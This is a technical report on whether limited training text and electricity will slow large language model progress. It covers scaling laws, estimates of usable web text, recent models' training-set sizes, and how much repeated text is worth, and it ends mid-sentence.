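# Training data and electricity as limits on the progress of large language models

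## Why does training a language model take so much text and electricity?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by picking one token after another. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens are about 800 billion words. The model computes the probabilities through a long calculation on the text so far. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them.

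The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts each token of a very large text collection from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the right tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token is the right answer. Developers can therefore use whatever text they can collect, which is mostly web pages, along with books, computer code and reference works.

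Post-training covers the later stages. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from human judges or from an automatic check of, say, a mathematical result. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Because the examples can be so few, the large demand for text comes from pretraining.

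### Scaling laws

Pretraining is usually measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a power law as the model, the dataset or the computation grows, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling lowers the loss by the same percentage. In their fits, doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5 percent and doubling the tokens by about 6 percent, provided nothing else limited performance.

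Those percentages largely explain why training takes so much text and electricity. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, small exponents mean that large multiples of computation reduce error only modestly. To match the last improvement, a developer has to multiply the inputs again.

The inputs also multiply each other. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic steps). Then

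C ≈ 6ND.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations (FLOP).

### How much text a given amount of compute calls for

With a fixed compute budget C, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Over the next two years, developers accordingly trained several big models on about 300 billion tokens each, regardless of model size.

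Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute, varied the size of the model and let the number of tokens follow. The loss traced a valley. Models that were too small lacked capacity, models that were too large used up the budget before they had read enough, and the bottom of the valley marked the compute-optimal size. As the budget grew, the best size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter:

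D ≈ 20N.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" argues that the advice in an earlier study, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", was skewed towards large models because the study estimated the results of short training runs from measurements taken partway through long ones, before the small adjustments that finish a run.

They then tested the rule. Gopher, an existing model from the same company, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. For about the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs shows where the gain came from:

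L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of language itself. The second term is the error due to a finite model, and the third is the error due to finite text. For Gopher these are about 0.05 and 0.25, so more than four-fifths of its avoidable error came from too little text. For Chinchilla they are 0.08 and 0.16. The total loss falls only from 1.99 for Gopher to 1.94 for Chinchilla, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.6 to 14.4 percent. This small improvement came with a gain of more than seven points on the exam.

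The two rules together give the text requirement for any budget. Since N = D/20, C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D, and so

D ≈ √(20C/6).

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For that budget, 20C/6 is 1.67 × 10^27, and its square root gives about 41 trillion tokens, with a model of about 2 trillion parameters. Because of the square root, a hundred times the compute requires only ten times the tokens. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, which implies 2.2 times (√5) as much text every year.

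The figure of 41 trillion tokens comes from the rule, and xAI may have used a different number. The estimate is also uncertain. For the same budget, the 2022 formula with its published coefficients gives a best split of about 120 trillion tokens and 0.7 trillion parameters. Its fitted exponents let text grow slightly faster than model size, and this difference becomes large because the budget is almost a thousand times Chinchilla's. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the number 20 as a calibration on real runs rather than a result that follows cleanly from the coefficients.

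The rule has held up within the range that researchers have tested. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 study's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. That ratio does depend on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better data lowered it. The formula also has a flaw that matters if text runs short. It implies that extra text helps small and large models equally, but in the experiments of *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), having less text hurt larger models more.

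Developers have moved away from the rule because it gives the best model for a fixed training cost but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with its size. A company that expects many users does better to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
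| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

The last row, from *Common Corpus* (2025), is 3,000 times the compute-optimal amount. Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a fraction of the parameters process each token. For these models, N in the compute formula counts only the active parameters, so the same amount of compute can process more text. Training past the compute-optimal amount and using a mixture of experts both raise the demand for text above what the 2022 rule would give.

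### From arithmetic to electricity

Every FLOP costs some energy. If a data center gets e useful FLOP out of each joule and the run lasts T seconds, the power it needs is

P = C/(e × T).

The efficiency e depends on the chip, how much of the time it does useful work, and how much power cooling and networking add. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, around 40 percent of its rated peak, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 145,000 of them for 100 days and draws about 230 megawatts throughout.

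Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a training run. The run uses the same total energy but draws twice the power, and a grid connection limits how much power a site can draw. Developers can therefore partly make up for a smaller connection by training for longer, and they have done so. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is released. After that point, more compute has to come from more chips or better ones.

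A developer who doubles the training text and keeps to 20 tokens per parameter also doubles the size of the model, which quadruples the compute and, on the same chips, the electricity needed for training.

### What data quality means

All of this counts tokens without regard to their content, but a trillion tokens of textbooks will train a better model than a trillion tokens of spam. Data quality here means how much a given number of tokens from a dataset improves the model trained on it. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add data quality to the 2022 formula by multiplying D^β in the last term by Q^γ. Q is 1 for clean text and lower for worse text, so poor text acts like a smaller amount of good text. When they damaged training text to seven different degrees, the loss followed the formula. They knew Q because they had added the damage themselves; if a tenth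 of the tokens are corrupt, for example, Q can be set at 0.9. There is no such figure for a few trillion tokens of web pages, and they leave Q to be chosen for each application.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no good definition for pretraining text and that its meaning varies drastically with the use. Without a standard measure of quality, developers take a small collection they trust, such as Wikipedia or a set of good answers to questions, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text. They then score every web document with the classifier and keep the top fraction.

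This kind of filtering works, but apparently mainly because it removes rubbish, and not, as its users supposed, because it finds text like the trusted collection. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered with increasing strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on school science questions, but beyond a point it made most of them worse at predicting the trusted collection itself. The classifier scores documents highly as much for being unlike the average web page as for being like the trusted collection. When the trusted collection consisted of mathematical web pages, strict filtering even lowered the science scores, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

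Nait Saada and colleagues propose a harder test. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier one. Mixtures of clean and deliberately dirtied documents passed this test, but the classifier's rankings failed it. According to *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), scoring documents one by one is also a weak way to judge a whole dataset, because the scores are reduced to an average or a cut-off, which researchers have typically checked on one model in one subject area. The remaining option is to train models on the candidate texts and compare them, which is expensive and gives results that depend on the tests used.

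### The conjecture

The idea that limits on training data and electricity will slow the progress of language models combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **Good text runs short, and developers turn to worse.** This needs demand to outgrow the stock of usable human text (estimates put the crossing within a few years), and it needs the replacement to train worse models, token for token.
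2. **Electricity limits training compute.** If so, developers who have the money and the chips will shrink or postpone runs for want of power.
3. **Owners withhold data.** The share of text under blocks, opt-outs and paywalls must be large, and models that train without it must do measurably worse.
4. **Regulation tightens both limits.** There should be cases in which a law removed text that a developer would have used, or held up a power supply.

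The 2022 formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a cap on text alone. With D fixed at 41 trillion tokens and the matching model of 2 trillion parameters, the error due to finite text is about 0.06 and the error due to the finite model is about 0.03. Unlimited electricity and an infinitely large model would remove only the 0.03. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, but it correctly shows that when one input stops growing, increasing the other reduces the error by less and less.

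Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* that good public text will run out, that private owners often refuse to share theirs, and that people and companies increasingly restrict scraping (the automatic copying of web pages). They conclude that these constraints together limit the size of model that is worth training. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, add the cost of computing and the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, which they think makes data harder and more expensive to collect. Both groups propose spreading training over many organisations or over people's phones, so a bleak outlook for ordinary training strengthens their case. Neither group shows that electricity is the binding limit. Both treat energy as an expense and an environmental burden, and the physical shortage that worries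 Shen and colleagues is of chips.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, expects good training data to become scarcer because of privacy concerns, legal claims on content and the spread of machine-written text online. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) suggests that rules like the GDPR may slow the development of large models. It adds that American privacy laws strict enough to matter might do little to slow developers in other countries, a doubt that applies to any national rule.

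## How much usable human text is there, and when will training use it up?

The claim that good text is running short depends largely on one forecasting model. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, and forecast that a single training run would use all of it by about 2028. Because training does not destroy text, "running out" here means that one language model's training set is as large as the whole stock, and developers can no longer enlarge it by collecting more public text.

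### Counting the text on the web

The model starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of these pages from word frequencies. If a word appears on one in every thousand pages of a large web sample, and Google reports 250 million results for it, then Google's index should contain about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

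They took the length of a page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages on which most open training sets draw. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text (a byte stores one English letter), and a token takes up about four bytes. So

raw tokens = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token.

The central values give 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion. The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The difference is probably because the published median comes from a simulation that drew each quantity from a range, and some of the ranges are lopsided.

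As a check, they also used statistics on the large platforms' users to estimate that people put 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024. They scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes closed platforms that search engines cannot read, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web, and 510 trillion is well below it.

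### From raw text to an effective stock

Much of this text is too poor to train on. To estimate how much is usable, Villalobos and colleagues relied on two filtering experiments. In one, filtering removed about 30 percent of a web collection, and the cleaned and deduplicated text (with repeated copies removed) trained better models than collections assembled by hand. In the other, ordinary filters cut the text to a fifth of its original size, a stricter filter removed half of what remained, and the resulting tenth produced the best model. They concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text and lose little performance. This range is more a judgement than a calculation, since the first experiment alone would put the figure at about 70 percent.

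The second adjustment raises the figure, because a model still learns something when it reads the same text again. In an experiment they cite, repetition could add at most 3 to 15 times the value of a single reading. They lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers usually make.

The effective stock after both adjustments is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If 20 percent of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text remain. Repeating that text during training triples its effective size to 300 trillion tokens, so two-thirds of the effective stock comes from repetition.

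### When demand reaches the stock

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, they would have 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, so the trend alone would reach the effective stock in 2028.

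Training sets cannot keep growing at that rate unless compute grows too. A second projection therefore starts from a forecast of the largest compute budgets and converts them into tokens with the compute-optimal rule. It closely follows the first projection until about 2030 and then falls below it. Weighted equally, the two projections give a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The effective stock would be about 400 trillion tokens by 2028, assuming the web grows by up to 10 percent a year. A compute-optimal run on that much text takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4.

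Training sets are growing so fast that a stock of text twice as large as estimated would last only about ten months longer. The date when it runs out depends more on the growth rate. If training sets grew by 50 percent a year instead of 140 percent, they would take more than eight years to go from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens.

The dates also assume 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who overtrains fivefold, at 100 tokens per parameter, uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and would use up the stock about a year earlier, in 2027. In Villalobos and colleagues' model of developers' profits, even hundredfold overtraining can be profitable under some assumptions about demand. Overtraining by that much would have used up the stock by 2025.

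Hiring people to write more text cannot increase the supply on this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Progress would continue for a time after training had used all the available text, because developers could hold the text at 300 trillion tokens and make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated from the 2022 scaling formula, with revised coefficients, that the gain could at most equal that from a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. This would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow over three to six years before reaching a plateau. In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the group, said that past the limit "you can't really scale up your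 models efficiently anymore".

### Why the 2022 forecast came too early

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with a median date in 2024. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors or votes from readers. They put the stock at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. To get this figure, they estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, then scaled it up on the assumption that these sources made up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set.

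Their projection of demand was about right. Training sets passed 11 trillion tokens in 2024, when the software company Databricks used 12 trillion for its model DBRX and Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. But the estimate of the stock of usable text was too low, and developers went on to use larger sets.

According to Villalobos and colleagues, two findings raised the estimate of usable text 10- to 25-fold. Carefully filtered web text trains models better than hand-picked collections, and because there is far more of it, the estimate rose fivefold. Experiments also showed that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Faster growth in training sets partly offset this increase. The 2022 study put that growth at about 1.7-fold a year (doubling every 16 months), and the 2024 version put it at 2.4-fold.

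The group had half expected this. Its summary of the 2022 results, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), called the assumption of unchanged trends unrealistic and suggested that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources. When polled, the team gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The stock of usable text depends on filtering and training methods as well as on how much people have written, so better methods could raise it again.

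### Weak points in the estimate of the stock

The estimate is now more than two years old, and some of its inputs are older. Its page-length figures end in 2021, and its compute forecast extends the trend observed from 2010 to 2022. Press warnings often repeat the same estimate. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cited Epoch AI for the view that good public text could run out within six years, which matches the end of the 2024 estimate's range.

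The size of the web is the most uncertain input. Villalobos and colleagues obtained their result counts through Google's interface for programmers, which gives numbers about twice as high as the ordinary search page. Using the search page's numbers would halve the estimated stock of text. An article in their bibliography puts Google's index at 400 billion documents, which would make the stock 1.6 times larger. Both alternative estimates lie within their interval, and either would move the date when training uses up the stock by less than a year.

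The growth of the web is also hard to measure. By the same word-count method, Google's index has stayed roughly constant for a decade. This may be because links break as fast as new pages appear (studies find that 2 to 16 percent break each year), or because Google limits the size of its index. If Google does limit it, the index would understate how much text a developer could collect. Counts of search results also include machine-written pages, which makes them overstate the amount of human text.

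Duplicate text could lower the figure further. The usable share of 10 to 40 percent applies to text without repeated copies, but the 510 trillion tokens come from unique pages, and different pages can contain much the same text. The model does not adjust separately for this overlap, and it does not subtract pages whose owners refuse to let developers use them.

The largest omission is non-public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. They leave this text out because using it would gravely violate users' privacy and because competing companies control it. Adding all of it would delay the date when training uses up the stock by only about a year and a half. Books matter even less, since they made up 15 to 20 percent of the training sets behind the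 2022 estimate, which implies fewer than 2 trillion words in a stock of 9 trillion.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

The forecast can now be compared with two more years of models. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, last updated in February 2026, lists what developers have published about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table combines some of the tracker's entries with information from two later reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

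| Model | Developer | Release | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 23 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 25 |
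| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 |

Between April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3, and April 2025, the largest disclosed training set grew from 15 to 40 trillion tokens, slightly faster than the earlier trend of 2.4-fold a year. No later model in the table exceeds 40 trillion. The earlier trend would have given 58 trillion in 2026, but the largest set in the table for that year has 33 trillion. Individual developers are still increasing the amount of text they use, but more slowly. DeepSeek went from 14.8 to 33 trillion tokens in about a year and a half, and Zhipu AI went from 23 to 28.5 trillion in seven months, growth rates of between 1.4- and 1.8-fold a year. If the largest disclosed sets grew 1.5-fold a year from here, they would reach 300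 trillion tokens in 2031 or 2032, at the late end of the forecast.

Epoch AI's *dataset size trend* gives a much higher rate of 3.7-fold a year, but it starts in 2010, when language models trained on a few million words. The same table implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Training sets may grow more slowly for reasons other than a shortage of text. A developer may lack the chips to train on more, or may prefer a smaller and better set. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba had used two months earlier, and describes the data as curated and high-quality.

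The totals are also a loose measure of how much human text each model used:

- Some of the tokens are machine-written. In the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, these make up 8 of the 17 trillion tokens behind Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, and more than half of those behind Microsoft's Phi-4.
- Some are images. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and Llama 4 Scout is also a multimodal model.
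- Developers count differently. As Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* explains, Epoch AI counts each distinct example once, whereas a developer's total may include repeated passes. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. The 12.5 trillion tokens of *Motif 3* would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers that its developers used for comparison.

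Different developers also use much of the same text. About 70 percent of the training set for *Motif 3* came from collections that Nvidia had published. A developer can therefore now get trillions of usable tokens without collecting the text itself, which suggests that text is not yet scarce at this scale.

### How much the leading laboratories' silence hides

This comparison leaves out the strongest models, since Epoch AI's table ends in August 2025 and contains no Claude or Gemini model. When a developer doesn't publish how much data it used, researchers have to infer the amount from estimates of compute, and the results vary widely. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and for Google's Gemini Ultra, but Epoch AI now lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion. The same table gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for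 the smaller version released on the same day. The larger number seems to have been inferred from compute. If it is right, OpenAI used more than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text that the 2024 model implies, and must have repeated text or added machine-written text.

How much of the web's text Grok 4 was trained on depends on numbers xAI has not published. The compute-optimal estimate is 41 trillion tokens, but it rises to about 92 trillion if xAI overtrained the model fivefold, and to about 130 trillion if it did so tenfold, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B. All three estimates would be lower if a large part of the compute went into reinforcement learning. xAI may therefore have used less than half of the distinct usable text on the web, or all of it and some of it twice.

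Training compute, at least, has grown as forecast. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the largest training run would go from Grok 4's level in mid-2025 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave the same year and size for the point when training would use up the available text. If the leading laboratories still increase text in step with compute, 2028 remains a reasonable date for them to reach that point. The slower growth among open-weight models would then mostly reflect smaller budgets.

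Some people in the industry think training has already used up the supply. Elon Musk said in a livestream that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. If he meant text, the claim does not fit the disclosed figures, since even 40 trillion tokens is well under half of the distinct usable stock. The claim is more plausible if he meant knowledge, because the remaining pages may mostly repeat facts already in the training sets.

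### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of text available varies widely by language. According to figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that Stan reports, Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content, against 49 percent for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese. If the same share holds for the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text worldwide, there are 1.3 trillion tokens in Chinese, or about 4 trillion with repetition, which is a ninth of what Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.

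That share may well be too low. Villalobos and colleagues found estimates of the English share ranging from 20 to 59 percent, and they worried that both Google and Common Crawl under-represent the web outside the West. Much of the text on the Chinese internet is also inside apps. Stan notes that WeChat, a messaging and publishing app, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share data with outside developers. Such apps hold large amounts of text, but only the companies that own them can train on it.

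Chinese developers have built very large training sets despite the shortage. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have two of the three largest in the table. Qwen 3's covers 119 languages and dialects, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a larger multilingual collection than the company's earlier ones, intended to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. A developer short of Chinese text can add English, code and mathematics, much of which carries over between languages. Text in other languages is a poorer substitute for knowledge recorded mainly in Chinese, such as local law, regional history or the practice of Chinese hospitals.

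The Chinese government treats data supply as a matter of national strategy. On 8 June 2026 the National Data Administration published a draft plan to have a broad range of validated datasets in place by 2028 (Jiang, 2026, *The world faces an AI data crunch*). The plan covers established sectors such as scientific research, manufacturing, agriculture, finance, healthcare and education, and newer ones such as self-driving cars and robots. It includes images, audio and video as well as text and code. Most of this data is specific to particular industries. It could make models more useful in Chinese factories and hospitals, but it would do less to replace the general Chinese prose that pretraining needs, much of which would still be inside WeChat and Douyin.

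## When good text runs short, is it better to repeat it or to add worse text?

A developer that has already trained on all the good text it can get can either repeat that text or loosen its filter and add text that the filter had rejected. Filtering removes most of the text in Common Crawl, a web archive. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) counts about 240 trillion tokens in the archive's pages from before 2023. Light cleaning, which removes pages that are not in English or that mostly repeat themselves, leaves a collection called RefinedWeb. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, puts RefinedWeb at 24 trillion tokens, including many near-duplicates. A classifier then selects the best tenth of those documents to form DCLM-Baseline, which has about 3.8 trillion tokens.

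A developer could match the 33 trillion training tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by training on DCLM-Baseline almost nine times, on RefinedWeb about one and a half times, or on a seventh of the raw archive. A shortage of text would do serious harm only if repeated good text and rejected text were both much less useful than fresh good text. Researchers have measured how useful each is, and a few have compared the two directly.

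### What repeated text is worth

Until 2023, most developers trained large language models on each text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what further passes would add. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. From the results they derived a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

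D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the effective amount of text, which replaces D in the 2022 scaling formula. The formula for D′ assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that adding up the passes then gives a geometric series, and that the exponential is a smooth approximation to its sum. The constant R* sets how fast the value falls. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it was about 15, so endless repetition could make a text worth at most 16 times its size.

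Suppose a developer has 10 trillion unique tokens. With 4 passes, R is 3 and the bracket is 0.18, so D′ is 10 + 10 × 15 × 0.18, or about 37 trillion. With 40 passes, R is 39 and the bracket is 0.93, so D′ is about 149 trillion.

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 400 | 149 | 0.36 |

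For a model of a given size, 40 passes over the same text take ten times the compute of 4 passes but yield only four times the effective text. The fortieth pass takes as much compute as the first but adds less than a tenth as much effective text.

The figure for 4 passes has good direct support. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters for 4 passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss on new text was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. The figure for 40 passes has much weaker support. In the formula, more repetition never makes a model worse, but some of their models did get worse, including ones trained for 44 passes. They left this out of the formula because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

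### Overfitting and its remedies

A model trained too many times on the same text overfits, which means it starts to memorise that text and predicts new text less well. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to avoid overfitting when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text and increased the number of passes and the model size as far as was useful.

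With the usual settings, a model of 300 million parameters improved with more passes at first and then got worse, which contradicts the 2023 formula. Larger models did not solve the problem. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The lowest loss this standard recipe could reach was about 3.75.

The first remedy was stronger regularisation, a general term for methods that discourage a model from fitting the details of its training text. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. For the largest models the best setting was about 30 times the customary one. Larger models then did better again, and the loss followed

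L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models that differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they read the text. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size, probably because each model picks up different features of the text. The estimated limit for ensembles, as the number and size of their models keep growing, is 3.17.

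Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as many tokens to reach the same loss as strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as many to match weight decay and ensembles together. Both figures rely on extrapolation to infinitely large models. The best models they actually trained saved less, 2.09-fold for a single model and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five. The savings persisted when they repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

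An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of the extra compute by training a single small model on the original text plus text generated by the ensemble. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

They also tried a more practical case, training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and used as an ensemble scored an average of 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised a single copy trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent, so the ensemble accounted for only part of the improvement. Stronger weight decay did not help here.

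These methods need less text but more compute. The best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the 200 million tokens eight times, which takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1,100 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same text.

### When to stop repeating

Several papers from 2026 replace the 2023 formula with ones that allow for overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. In its simplest form, their formula is

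L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

In the first three terms, a repeated token counts the same as a new one. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its text. The constant P depends on how the model is trained, and using ten times the usual weight decay lowered it by about 70 percent.

Researchers tested the approach by training the model that each formula recommended. The recommendations differed widely for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better.

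| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 scaling formula | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 repetition formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four-parameter version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

After a few passes through a text, a developer with spare compute gains more from enlarging the model than from repeating the text further. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised smaller models and more passes.

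Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided fitted formulas where they could. For each model trained on repeated text, they looked up how many fresh tokens a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. Their main set of models had 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, whatever the size of the model and the length of training. After that the value fell. Repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after about

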